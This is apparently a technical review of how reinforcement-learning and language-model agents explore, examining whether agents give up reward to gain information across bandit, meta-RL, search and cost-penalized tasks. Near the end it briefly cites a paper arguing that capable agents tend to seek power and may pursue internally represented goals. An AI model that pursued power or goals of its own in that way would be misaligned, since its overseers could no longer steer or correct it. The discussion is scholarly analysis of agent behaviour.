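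Suppose there are three arms, and each payout rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The player pulls arm A once. If it pays, high rates become more likely for A, and A has a 1 in 2 chance of producing the highest of the next three draws. If it doesn't pay, that chance is 1 in 6. The player therefore sometimes leaves an arm that has just paid and sometimes returns to one that hasn't.

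The player pulls an arm with an uncertain payoff because that arm happened to produce the highest draw, and gains information as a by-product. No step in this procedure estimates what a pull would teach or how much that would improve later rewards. The inventor and users of the algorithm may still value it for those rewards.

With $\gamma_{\text{episode}}$ at zero, the network predicts only immediate reward. Networks trained this way normally predict an average, which doesn't vary. If the predictions varied like random draws, choosing the action with the highest one would resemble Thompson sampling. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that a transformer's output can behave like a random draw because it depends so intricately on a long, messy record. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling.

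Their main evidence comes from running the agent without cross-episode credit many times in the same bandit task, with different random play in its memory each time. Its choices varied widely between runs at first, then became more predictable as it gained experience. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but varied choices are not enough to show Thompson sampling, in which the probability of choosing an arm equals that arm's chance of being the best, as with the half and the sixth above. An agent with no reason to prefer any arm would also vary its first choices if they depended on irrelevant details in its memory.

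The kind of draw also matters. Rentschler and Roberts describe sampling from the distribution of rewards, whereas Thompson sampling draws from the distribution of payout rates. If the player knows that two arms pay at rates of 0.6 and 0.4, Thompson sampling would always choose the better one. A player that drew a reward of 1 or 0 for each arm, and broke ties at random, would keep choosing the worse arm 40% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that they have not established the mechanism theoretically.

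### A greedy agent can look like an explorer

A simpler explanation needs no random draws. Suppose the network learns to predict average immediate reward perfectly. In the three-arm example, it gives an untried arm a value of 1/2, an arm that has succeeded once 2/3, and an arm that has failed once 1/3. An agent that always takes the highest value stays after a success and tries a new arm after a failure. It averages 0.58 on its second pull, compared with 0.53 for Thompson sampling. The agent tries new arms, learns from them and gets more reward as a result, without ever giving up any expected immediate reward.

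This agent can settle on an arm too early. If it stays with its current arm when values are tied, it never leaves its first arm in about 31% of tasks. Those arms have an average reward rate of 0.81, so the agent does well, but in about a third of those tasks an untried arm is better.

*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in simulations with five arms whose rewards varied around different averages. Over the first 50 pulls, a purely greedy policy averaged 0.91 per pull and Thompson sampling averaged 0.77. Over 300 pulls they were almost equal, at 1.01 and 1.00. But in 25% of its runs, the greedy policy never chose the best arm again after pull 50, while Thompson sampling did so in every run. *Thompson Sampling with Less Exploration is Fast and Optimal* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also found that replacing some of Thompson sampling's choices with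 greedy ones improves its theoretical guarantees on regret.

High reward in a bandit is therefore weak evidence of exploration, even when it exceeds Thompson sampling's. The greedy explanation also fits the drop in Frozen Lake. Once an agent has found one route to the goal, looking for a shorter one usually lowers its expected reward in the current episode, and only later episodes can make up for the loss. Rentschler and Roberts instead suggest that the drop occurs because pseudo-Thompson sampling becomes less accurate when the network has to predict rewards further ahead. Their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

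Wang and colleagues' bandit would be a stricter test, because neither a greedy agent nor Thompson sampling would give up reward to pull the informative arm. If an agent without cross-episode credit learned to pull that arm, neither greedy choice nor Thompson sampling could explain it.

### Do transformers really sample like this?

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) can also explore without credit for later rewards. During training, it receives a record of pulls and learns to predict the best arm, which the trainer already knows. In a new task, it picks each arm at random, using its predicted probabilities. When the record is short, those probabilities are spread over several arms, so it tries several.

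*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that a version of the DPT can be viewed as implementing posterior sampling, which is called Thompson sampling when applied to bandits. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) proves that transformers trained this way can approximate Thompson sampling in linear bandits, where an arm's average reward depends on its known features. These results make the pseudo-Thompson hypothesis less far-fetched, but they concern networks that learn to predict the best action, while Rentschler and Roberts's network learned to predict rewards.

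Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether the DPT and two variants behave this way in practice. They checked two properties that any posterior sampler must have:

- In the simplest bandits, only the number of pulls of each arm and their total reward should matter. Rearranging the record should leave the choice probabilities unchanged.
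- The model's probabilities should not drift predictably. If it favours arm 2 with probability 40%, then after many possible continuations generated from its own predictions, the average should still be 40%.

All three models failed every test of the first property. The two variants, which also predict rewards and so can generate continuations, failed almost every test of the second. Each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect even small departures from posterior sampling, so the failures alone don't show that the models are far from it. But one variant still failed despite closely matching Thompson sampling's regret in bandits with normally distributed rewards, so an agent can evidently perform like Thompson sampling while choosing its actions in another way.

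### Exploring by imitation

An agent can also learn to explore by copying an algorithm that explores. In one experiment, Chen, Chen and colleagues gave a language model a reward of 1 whenever it chose the same arm as UCB, and 0 otherwise. UCB explores because it gives rarely tried arms a bonus, so the model had to explore to match it. The model could learn from each choice separately, without credit for later bandit rewards.

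The resulting agent chose the best arm in 86% of 300 pulls, compared with 81% for UCB. It was also greedier than its teacher, because its written reasoning usually calculated the bonus from the number of times it had pulled each arm and left out the total number of pulls. In UCB, the bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing with the total, so the algorithm eventually tries that arm again, whereas the agent could abandon it for good. In 7.8% of runs, the agent never chose the best arm again after pull 50, compared with 3.1% for UCB.

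This agent's exploration raised later reward, but training had reinforced that exploration only for matching the teacher. To establish why an agent learned a behaviour, one therefore has to know what training rewarded, not just whether the behaviour is useful.

### Other experiments on cross-episode credit

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran another test with a language-model agent in *MAGE*. The agent had three attempts at each task and wrote a reflection on each attempt to guide the next. In one comparison, they removed the credit that earlier attempts receive from later ones. The agent still improved between attempts, but its final success rate was lower than with the full method.

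That difference is hard to attribute to the missing credit, because the full method also rewards improvement over the previous attempt instead of plain success. A version that kept the credit and rewarded plain success did well on household tasks but gained only about 0.8 percentage points between attempts in an online-shopping task. The improvement that remained without credit is not clear evidence of exploration either, because an agent that tries to succeed every time can fail, write down what went wrong, and do better on its next attempt without having explored deliberately.

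Other researchers have varied the amount of credit for later rewards. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, the best cross-episode discount was about 0.6 for a box-pushing puzzle and online shopping, and about 0.9 for Minesweeper. *Learning to Explore* (2026) reports that as the discount rose from 0.5 to 1, agents took more steps before committing to a decision, and that too high a discount led them to collect redundant information. In these systems, credit for later rewards does affect how much agents explore, but more exploration isn't always better.

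Setting a discount to zero may not completely remove the influence of later rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a test in which one action raises reward now but lowers it at the next step. A learner with a discount of zero should always take that action, but some algorithms learned to avoid it. This is less of a concern for Rentschler and Roberts's bandit agent, because its own choices did not generate its training data and its target contained only the immediate reward.

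### Searching out of habit

An agent may also search because searching led to later rewards in training, even if the information it finds is now useless. Those rewards trained the general behaviour, but later reward can't explain why the agent searches in this case.

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) trained RL² agents on a bandit with a safe arm and an uncertain arm. The safe arm always gave a reward of 0. The uncertain arm's mean reward varied between tasks, averaging −1 but sometimes exceeding 0. The agents learned to try the uncertain arm when trials were long enough and its mean varied enough between tasks. Lange and Sprekeler then counted how often the agents pulled it in test tasks where its mean was always −1. This count measures exploration much more directly than total reward does. Each pull in these tasks lost a point on average, and the agents could not use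 anything they learned from it to do better than the safe arm. They could not know this in advance, so trying the uncertain arm was sensible given their training.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained a language model to answer questions with a search tool, using a reward based only on its final answer. By training step 50, the model searched on almost every question, including those it could answer from memory. The share of searches it made after finding enough evidence rose to about half. The reward did not discourage this, because an unnecessary search lowered the reward only if it made the answer worse. When the researchers added a fixed penalty for searching, the model cut necessary searches too, and its accuracy collapsed. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) documents unnecessary searching more widely and reports that it is particularly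 pronounced in reasoning models.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested what happens when the search tool stops working and returns only irrelevant text. When the tool never recovered, one of their agents, Search-R1, which had learned to search through reinforcement learning, kept searching until its budget ran out on 45% of questions. At any given step, it was no more likely to stop after a longer run of failures.

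Search-R1 also labelled most genuine results useless, so it may have been poor at telling good results from bad. Other models in the study recognised 97–100% of the broken tool's results as useless, but most of them still rarely stopped, even after five in a row. The instructions didn't mention the search limit or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing may have looked harmless. But when the researchers told the smaller models both facts, those models mostly searched until their last permitted action and then answered.

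## Do language-model agents pay for information?

A language-model agent can give up reward for information in two ways. If it has several attempts at a task, it can accept a lower chance of success on the first to learn something that helps on the next. If the designer has set an explicit penalty for each test, search or question, the agent can accept that penalty to get the information. Explicit penalties make the loss easy to see, but a loss on the first attempt is much harder to identify, partly because headline results often count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

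### Three attempts at the same task

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* introduced LaMer, which gives a language model up to three attempts at each task:

1. The agent reads a text description of the situation, writes its next action, and continues until the attempt ends.
2. If the attempt succeeds, the trial is over.
3. If it fails, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
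4. The task restarts from the same initial state, and the agent's prompt now includes its earlier attempts and reflections.

In LaMer, a success earns a reward of 10 and a failure earns 0. When training adjusts an action, it counts reward from the current attempt in full, from the next attempt at 60%, and from the one after that at 36%. Ignoring any discounting within an attempt, a success is therefore worth 10 from the start of the trial if it comes on the first attempt, 6 on the second, and 3.6 on the third. Because reward counts from the first step, a failed first attempt lowers the score.

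Information is worth less to a LaMer agent than to the robot chef, which could use the pots in every later episode. The agent can win only once per trial, and what it learns on the first attempt matters only if that attempt fails. It should never pass up a certain win, but it may benefit from taking a risk that teaches it something.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks. In MineSweeper, a 6 × 6 board hides three mines. Opening a safe cell shows how many mines are next to it, and opening a mine ends the attempt. In Webshop, the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description, such as men's loafers in a given colour and size for under $70. In Sokoban, it has to push two boxes onto their targets. The agent can see the whole board in Sokoban, while the other two tasks hide information from the agent.

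The strongest baseline was GiGPO, an RL algorithm that trained the same model on separate attempts. LaMer also used GiGPO but linked its attempts, which is the main difference between the two. The table gives success rates in percent. The last two columns count a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded.

| Task | First attempt: LaMer / GiGPO | Within two attempts | Within three attempts |
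|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | 44.1 / 52.0 | 66.4 / 54.9 | 74.4 / 55.1 |
| Webshop | 67.8 / 73.4 | 84.4 / 74.6 | 89.1 / 75.2 |
| Sokoban | 42.4 / 41.6 | 52.0 / 43.6 | 55.9 / 44.1 |

### Is the lower first score a price?

On the first attempt, LaMer did worse than GiGPO in both tasks that hide information and slightly better in Sokoban, where everything is visible, as one would expect if the agent gave up early success for information. In MineSweeper, for example, the board stays the same between attempts, so an agent that opens a risky cell and hits a mine knows where that mine is next time.

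However, more varied behaviour could also explain this pattern. The GiGPO agent mostly repeats itself. After failing a MineSweeper board once, it won only 6% of its second attempts, compared with 40% for LaMer. When each agent played the same tasks many times, LaMer's sequences of actions also varied more than GiGPO's. An agent that varies its actions more might do slightly worse on its first attempt and still gain more from retries, even if it learned nothing between attempts.

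Variety alone could in principle produce gains as large as LaMer's. If an agent with no memory had a 44.1% chance of winning each attempt on every board, it would win at least once in three attempts on 82.5% of boards, more than LaMer's 74.4%. The corresponding figures are 96.7% for Webshop and 80.9% for Sokoban, also above LaMer's results. These figures are upper limits, because boards vary in difficulty and an agent without memory gains less from retrying the harder ones. Even so, a rising success rate alone does not show that the agent learned from its first attempt.

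Other results suggest that LaMer's agents did use their memory, because their success depended on what they carried forward. Agents that kept only their reflections solved 80.5% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts, while agents that kept only the record of their actions solved 69.5%. The gap was wider in Sokoban, at 56.4% against 34.8%. But Sokoban has no hidden information to discover, so an agent can evidently learn from a failed attempt without having given up anything to make it informative.

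LaMer's lower first-attempt score may also be partly due to less practice at first attempts. For each task in a training update, LaMer played eight trials of up to three attempts, while GiGPO played 24 single attempts. The total experience was about the same, but LaMer made only a third as many first attempts.

LaMer's lower first-attempt score also disappeared when the researchers trained a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. LaMer's agent won 47.7% of MineSweeper boards on the first attempt, and GiGPO's won 39.1%. LaMer's agent could still have been giving up some early success for information. The no-information comparator here would be the best policy for an agent with only one attempt. GiGPO's score is only a rough estimate of that policy's score, and it was probably too low in the Llama experiment.

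The agent's reflections don't settle the question. In one printed in the paper, the agent recommends opening a cell because it isn't next to any opened cell, then says the same cell is next to an opened cell showing a 2. This is only one example, but it is a reason to doubt that the written plan explains the agent's choices.

Three experiments would help to separate a payment from a side effect:

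- **Wipe the memory between attempts.** If varied behaviour explains the gains, the success rate within three attempts should stay about the same.
- **Change the number of attempts and tell the agent.** An agent that pays for information should play more safely when it has only one attempt. LaMer's prompts don't give the number of attempts left, although the agent can recognise a first attempt because there are no reflections yet.
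- **Examine individual moves.** There are only 7,140 ways to place three mines on 36 cells, so a researcher could calculate the exact chance of a mine under each cell. A payment would show up as a move that lowers the chance of winning the current attempt but reveals more that is useful in the next. If the agent were merely inconsistent, its risky moves would be no more informative than its other moves.

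### How success within three attempts hides the loss

The abstract of *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* reports that LaMer gains 11, 14 and 19 percentage points over RL, measured by success within three attempts. (The abstract gives the 14 for MineSweeper and the 19 for Webshop, but the results table has them the other way round.) These figures don't show that LaMer was behind RL on the first attempt, by 7.9 points in MineSweeper and 5.6 in Webshop, though the results table includes the first-attempt scores.

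Success within three attempts counts a win on the third attempt the same as a win on the first, whereas LaMer's training gives later wins less credit. Under the training weights of 10, 6 and 3.6 for wins on the first, second and third attempts, LaMer averages 6.0 points per trial in MineSweeper and GiGPO averages 5.4. In Webshop, the averages are 7.9 and 7.4. LaMer is still ahead, so its lower first-attempt score was worthwhile under its own objective, whatever caused it, but its lead is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

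Memory also accounts for part of the gap between LaMer and GiGPO in the main comparison, where the GiGPO agent had no record of its earlier attempts. When the agent could see its previous attempts and reflections, its success within three attempts rose from 55.1% to 60.4% in MineSweeper and from 44.1% to 47.9% in Sokoban, but fell slightly in Webshop. LaMer remained well ahead in all three.

The relevant figure depends on how many attempts a user can make. Someone who wants an agent to buy shoes would probably prefer the one that gets the order right on the first attempt 73.4% of the time. In the simulation, a failed attempt restarts the task, but in a real shop it could leave the customer with the wrong shoes.

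### Masking the early answers of a search agent

MR-Search, the system in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, answers questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. After each answer, the agent reflects, searches again and gives another answer. Unlike LaMer's agent, it isn't told whether an answer was right, so the trial continues even after a correct one.

By default, every answer counts equally toward the training score. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an agent that answers four times scores 4 if every answer is right and 2 if only the last two are. If the optional E-RL²-style mask excludes the first two answers from the score, the agent scores 2 in both cases.

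The researchers tested a version with two exploration attempts followed by two scored ones. The table gives the accuracy of the final answer in percent.

| Dataset | Every answer counts | Early answers masked |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 50.2 | 48.3 |
| TriviaQA | 66.6 | 65.1 |
| PopQA | 47.2 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA | 46.8 | 44.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 43.6 | 39.4 |
| MuSiQue | 22.1 | 21.8 |
| Bamboogle | 45.2 | 44.0 |
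| ASearcher | 41.3 | 43.2 |

Masking lowered accuracy on the first seven datasets, by 1.7 points on average, and raised it by 1.9 points on ASearcher, whose questions need longer searches. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. It also describes the experiment inconsistently, attributing the gain on ASearcher to "assigning rewards to the first episode", which is the opposite of masking it.

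Masking usually didn't help, probably because searching rarely conflicts with answering well. Reading another article tends to improve the current answer as well as later ones, so the reward for the first answer already encourages the agent to search. Masking that reward discards useful feedback without removing any obstacle to exploration. In the deceptive tasks that Norman and Clune studied, by contrast, early reward discouraged exploring.

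The researchers also ran the opposite experiment, in which each attempt received credit only for its own answer. Average accuracy on the first seven datasets fell from 46.0% to 43.8%, close to the masked version's 44.2%. Early attempts therefore seem to benefit both from their own reward and from credit for later answers. But neither experiment penalized searching, so the results can't show whether the agent would give up anything to search.

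### Rewarding improvement between attempts

Yang and colleagues calculate MAGE's reward for improvement from the task reward $R_n$ of each attempt, with $R_0$ set to 0:

$$D_n = R_n - R_{n-1}.$$

Over three attempts, the improvements add up to

$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3.$$

The first two rewards cancel, so the total depends only on the last attempt. The robot chef that searched first and earned 0, 6 and 8 would have improvements of 0, 6 and 2, for a total of 8. The one that cooked immediately and earned 5 each time would have improvements of 5, 0 and 0, for a total of 5. Reward lost in the early attempts doesn't lower the total, just as when only the last episode counts.

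This is the objective that Yang and colleagues state for MAGE, but the return they use to train each action discounts later attempts by a factor of 0.6, so the early rewards no longer cancel. Leaving aside discounting within attempts, their printed formula gives the first attempt a return of

$$D_1 + 0.6\,D_2 + 0.72\,D_3 = 0.4\,R_1 - 0.12\,R_2 + 0.72\,R_3.$$

The 0.72 arises because the formula adds the full return of each later attempt, which already includes the attempts after it, and so counts the third improvement twice. This also gives the second attempt a small negative weight, which would be a strange thing to intend. The paper describes the formula as inspired by LaMer's, which counts each later attempt once. Under that version the first attempt's return would be

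$$D_1 + 0.6\,D_2 + 0.36\,D_3 = 0.4\,R_1 + 0.24\,R_2 + 0.36\,R_3.$$

The difference is large enough to change which robot does better:

| How the improvements add up | Searches first (0, 6, 8) | Cooks at once (5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 8 | 5 |
| Discount of 0.6, formula as printed | 5.04 | 5 |
| Discount of 0.6, each attempt counted once | 4.32 | 5 |

The first attempt still has a weight of 0.4 under both discounted versions, so MAGE's training does penalize an early failure. The paper overlooks this when explaining its results. It argues that the agent has no incentive to do well in the first two attempts and may trail other methods there, so the paper emphasizes results from the third attempt onward.

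In Sokoban, MAGE's success rate started at 40.6% and reached 77.3%. In Webshop, it rose from 66.4% to 100% by the fifth attempt. Yang and colleagues say the slow start in Sokoban confirms that their objective encourages strategic probing over cautious play. That reading is generous because the Sokoban agent can see the whole board. Their measure also counts a success on any attempt so far, so it cannot fall with more attempts. Three independent attempts, each with a 40.6% chance of success, would reach 79% on this measure.

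Their results also raise doubts about how reliably LaMer beats ordinary RL. When they trained LaMer themselves, it scored lower than GiGPO in Sokoban (68.8% against 71.9%) and Webshop (70.3% against 79.7%). They let the model reason at length before acting, whereas the LaMer researchers had turned this off. A model that reasons more may have less to gain from linked attempts.

### Paying for each test

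Stating the penalty for gathering information removes much of this ambiguity. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave language-model agents tasks in which each information-gathering step multiplies the final reward by a stated factor below 1. With a factor of 0.8, for example, an agent that makes two checks and then succeeds earns 0.64 instead of 1.

Their simplest task is a version of Pandora's Box, a classic search problem. One of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can check boxes before choosing, and each check multiplies the reward. Suppose the chances are 50%, 30% and 20%. If the agent guesses at once, it earns 0.5 on average. If it first checks the likeliest box at a factor of 0.6, it earns

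$$0.6 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6) = 0.48,$$

because half the time it finds the prize, and otherwise it has a 60% chance of guessing right between the other two. Checking isn't quite worth it. At a factor of 0.8, the best plan is to check a second box if the first is empty, which earns 0.72, so the agent should check.

In 100 such problems, Qwen3-8B followed the researchers' reference strategy 94% of the time when its prompt gave the odds for each box and it could reason in writing. It did so 23% of the time without the odds, and 20% of the time with the odds but no written reasoning. An agent can't work out the best choice without knowing the odds, so the 23% is unsurprising. The 20% is more informative because the agent had the information it needed.

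The 94% may not be the exact rate of optimal play. The rule in the paper's main text is to guess only when the most likely box has a probability above the discount factor, but an agent following it in the first example would check when guessing is slightly better. Average reward is a safer measure. The agent with the odds and written reasoning earned 0.625, while the reference strategy earned 0.649 and the agent without the odds earned 0.476.

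In more realistic tasks, the agent has to estimate the odds. Ding and colleagues gave the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer from memory or after one search. If it searched, the reward for a correct answer was multiplied by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. Searching raised accuracy from 22.6% to 57.8%. At a factor of 0.5, searching before answering earns an average reward of about 0.29, so the agent should search only if its chance of being right from memory is below 29%.

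Models are poor at judging that chance, so the researchers asked the model how confident it was and corrected that confidence using past results. This correction is the calibration in the paper's title. It cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3. With the corrected confidence in its prompt, the model searched more when searching reduced the reward slightly and less when it reduced the reward heavily, but its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. Always searching was right more than twice as often as never searching but earned less reward, 0.213 compared with 0.226.

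### Training with a price doesn't guarantee a response to it

The third task in *Calibrate-Then-Act* shows what RL does when actions carry explicit penalties. The agent has to write a program that reads a data file and answers a question about it. It doesn't know three details of the file's format, such as which character separates the columns, though the filename gives hints. Each test reveals one detail and shrinks the reward by one factor, and each run of the program shrinks it by another. The ratio between the two penalties varies from problem to problem.

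Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.8 and the agent can guess each detail correctly 67% of the time, roughly the average for the best guess from the filename. If each run of the program multiplies the reward by 0.89, testing all three details first earns 0.46, while running the program on a guess and testing only if it fails earns 0.56 on average. If each run multiplies the reward by 0.41, testing first earns 0.21 and guessing first earns 0.18. An agent that takes these factors into account should therefore guess first when the factor for a run is 0.89 and test first when it is 0.41.

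Ordinary RL didn't teach the agent to do this. After training on the discounted reward, the agent ran at least one test before its first attempt at the program in every task, whatever the relative price. Its average reward did improve:

| Agent | Tests per task | Program runs per task | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Untrained, given estimated odds | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
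| Trained with RL | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Trained with RL, given estimated odds | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

The RL agent learned to run fewer tests on average, but it did not learn to use the penalty to decide whether to test first. When it was given odds estimated by a small model trained to predict formats from filenames, it sometimes guessed first, and did so more often when the penalty for running the program was relatively small. Reward again improved modestly.

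All four agents visibly give up reward for information, because each test lowers the reward for a correct answer by a known amount and testing earns no bonus. But the untrained model already ran more tests than the trained ones, so RL reduced an existing habit of testing that gave up too much reward, rather than teaching the model to make that trade. In Wang and colleagues' bandit, by contrast, an agent that started with random weights learned to pull the informative arm because doing so led to later reward.

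### Learning when to stop asking

An agent can also learn when to stop gathering information without being penalized for gathering it. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide when a simulated doctor had asked a patient enough questions. One model asks the questions, a second decides after each answer whether to continue, and a third then gives the diagnosis. CaRT trains only the second model, so the training affects how much information the system gathers but not which questions it asks.

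The training data come in pairs:

1. The researchers find a conversation in which one question and its answer raise the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points. They label this conversation "stop".
2. They replace that last question and answer with others that leave the chance of a correct diagnosis below 30%. They label the altered conversation "continue".
3. Another language model writes an explanation for each label, and the stopping model learns to produce both the explanation and the decision.

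The two conversations are almost identical, so the model can't get both right by relying on their length. When trained on ordinary examples instead, a model became more likely to stop as conversations went on, regardless of what the patient had revealed.

The CaRT paper compared each model with a rule that always stopped after that model's average number of questions. CaRT led to more correct diagnoses than the rule, while the untrained model and the one trained on ordinary examples did about as well as the rule. On skin conditions, which were not in the training data, CaRT still beat the rule, but by less, and the other two models did worse than the rule. A version of CaRT that decided when a model had reasoned long enough about mathematics problems improved accuracy while using less text.

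The written explanations had mixed effects. On 102 paired conversations, a version of CaRT without them correctly chose whether to stop 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the full version and 57% for the untrained model. The researchers suspect that the version without explanations overfitted to familiar kinds of examples.

Liu and colleagues define the goal with a discount for every question, but their training labels depend only on the chance of a correct diagnosis. In the version with additional RL, the model earns 1 point for stopping when that chance is at least 50% or continuing when it is lower, and loses 1 point otherwise. Suppose the chance is 60% and one more question would raise it to 95%. Asking would be well worth a small penalty, but the model earns the point for stopping. If the chance is 40% and no remaining question would help, it earns the point for continuing. CaRT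 therefore trains a model to recognise when it knows enough, which is useful for deciding how much reward to give up for information but doesn't show that the model would give up any.

### From 134 spent on inspections to 27

Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the most striking example of an agent learning to limit its spending in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*. They generate training tasks by solving a mathematical problem, then having a language model turn it into a realistic scenario with tools and hidden information. Because they already have the solution, they can score the agent exactly. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on three kinds of task (inventory control, delivery routing and negotiation) and tested it on those and eight others.

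One of the eight was a search problem in which the agent can inspect any number of options before choosing one, and each option has its own inspection fee. The printed example has 14 options. After two cheap inspections, the untrained model had found the option it would eventually choose, but it went on to inspect all 14 and spent 134 in total. The option was worth 93.29, so the model finished with a loss of 40.71. The trained model chose the same option but stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, and finished with a gain of 66.29.

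Even eight inspections may have been too many, depending on what the agent could expect from the remaining options. If the best option so far is worth 93 and another has a 10% chance of being worth 120, inspecting it gains 2.7 on average, so the agent should inspect it only if doing so deducts no more than 2.7. The trained model wrote in its reasoning that further inspections would reduce its gain unless they revealed something dramatically better. This is roughly the right comparison, but the model didn't calculate the odds.

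Shen and colleagues present the transcripts as illustrations, not as estimates of how often such behaviour occurs. The average result for this kind of task is much less impressive. On a scale where 0 is the result of inspecting everything and 1 is the best possible choice with hindsight, the model's score rose from 0.310 to 0.376 over 100 tasks. This was the smallest gain among the 11 kinds of task, and it comes from one training run and one evaluation round. The model had not trained on this kind of task, and at most a little of its restraint carried over to it.

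In another printed example, the trained model gathered more information than the untrained one. Inspecting an item used a turn but no money. The untrained model inspected four of the eight items before it began to spend its budget, while the trained model inspected all eight and achieved the best possible score.

The researchers also compared two versions of five kinds of task, one in which the agent had to gather the hidden information and one that revealed it at the start. Training raised the average score from 0.204 to 0.815 when the agent had to gather the information, and from 0.231 to 0.875 when it was given the information. The gains were nearly equal, so most of the improvement on those tasks must have come from acting better over many steps rather than from gathering information better.

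## What can a visible sacrifice show about instrumental behaviour?

When an agent gives up reward for information, immediate reward can't fully explain its choice. In the five-pull bandit problem, an agent that maximized only its next reward would never try the uncertain arm. An agent that tries it first loses 0.2 on average and gets information worth 0.6.

The size of the sacrifice matters as well. An agent with a novelty bonus might also accept the loss of 0.2, but it would do so even for useless information. If an agent accepts the loss only when the information is worth more, neither immediate reward nor a novelty bonus explains its behaviour well. The best remaining explanation is that later reward shaped the behaviour.

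### What the argument leaves open

The sacrifice is a loss only in the short term, since exploring first earns more over all five pulls. The outer loop reinforced exploring because of this higher total, so the early loss is not evidence that the agent acts against its training objective.

The sacrifice is also weak evidence of planning. The best policy for the five-pull problem needs only three instructions: pull the uncertain arm first, keep pulling it if it gives a reward, and otherwise switch to the safe arm. A program with only those instructions would give up the same 0.2 without predicting anything. In Wang and colleagues' bandit, the informative arm is always the eleventh, so a fixed habit could produce the sacrifice there too.

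"Instrumental" can therefore mean two things. In the weaker sense, an agent gathers information because doing so led to later reward in training. In the stronger sense, the agent represents a goal and chooses to gather information as a means to it. A well-judged sacrifice supports the weaker claim. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, warn against assuming the stronger one. Reward changes a network during training and so affects how it behaves elsewhere, but this doesn't ensure that it will pursue reward in unfamiliar situations. They think very capable agents may come to pursue internally represented goals, but they label this as speculation.

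### The price and the source of credit

Even the weaker claim requires that later reward trained the behaviour and that the agent responds to how much reward it must give up to get information. Masking early rewards makes it easier to trace the behaviour to later reward, but the agent's response to the sacrifice is easier to see when scoring starts from the first step.

E-RL² masks the rewards from exploratory episodes, so if there is no bonus for information, only rewards from later episodes can directly reinforce an exploratory action. However, the same network also acts in the scored episodes, and habits learned there from immediate reward may carry over. An agent that moves at random will also discover things, so exploration has to be better than chance to count as evidence of instrumental behaviour.

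But the masked agent's score doesn't fall when it explores on an unscored pull. If the first of the five pulls is unscored, the agent could lose 100 points on it and still get the same score. Its exploration therefore doesn't show how much reward it would give up to explore.

If every reward counts, losing 100 points would make exploring a terrible policy, so the agent's choices can show how it responds to that loss. But immediate reward may reinforce the same choices. If the uncertain arm gave a reward in 60% of tasks, an agent would pull it first for the immediate reward alone.

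A true sacrifice removes this ambiguity. If exploring lowers expected immediate reward, then training on immediate reward discourages exploring and can't have produced it. A researcher can calculate whether exploring involves such a sacrifice in a small bandit, but in a complex task no one knows the best policy for an agent that ignores information, which is why LaMer's lower first-attempt score was hard to interpret.

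| Training setup | If the agent explores | If the agent doesn't explore |
|---|---|---|
| Every reward counts, and exploring lowers early reward | Later reward probably trained it, unless a bonus, imitation or earlier training did | The information may not be worth the loss, or the agent may have failed to learn |
| Every reward counts, and exploring also raises early reward | Immediate reward may be enough to explain it | The agent has probably failed to learn, since exploring has no drawback |
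| Early rewards are masked, with no information bonus | Later reward probably trained it if it is better than chance, but its price limit is unknown | Lost early reward can't be the reason; the information may be useless, or the agent may not have learned to use it |
| The agent earns a bonus for information | The bonus may be enough to explain it | The bonus may be too small, or training may have failed |

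The right-hand column is the easier one to misread. An agent can learn to avoid exploring even when exploring would be the best policy, as Norman and Clune's deceptive tasks showed. Turner and Tadepalli give a similar example from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. The DQN algorithm explores too poorly to train an agent that leaves the first room, whatever reward the designer assigns to items elsewhere, so the agent's failure to leave is not evidence of whether leaving would be useful.

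We can separate the explanations by giving the agent the information without making it give up any reward. If it uses the information well but still won't sacrifice reward to get it when doing so is clearly worthwhile, the problem lies in its decision to explore. If it ignores the information, it hasn't yet learned the skill that would make exploring worthwhile.

### A test on the five-pull problem

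A better experiment would keep the price but also establish where the credit comes from. It would vary three things separately:

- **The price.** A fee or subsidy applies only to the first pull of the uncertain arm. With a fee of 0.1, for example, the expected loss on that pull rises from 0.2 to 0.3.
- **The usefulness of the information.** The uncertain arm always averages 0.3, so the loss on the first pull doesn't change, but the payouts behind that average do. If the arm pays 1 in 30% of tasks, knowing the type of task is worth 0.15 per later pull. If it pays 0.75 in 40% of tasks, the knowledge is worth 0.10. If it pays 0.5 in 60% of tasks, the first pull still reveals the type of task, but the agent can never use this to beat the safe arm.
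- **The remaining horizon.** The trial can have two pulls, five or more.

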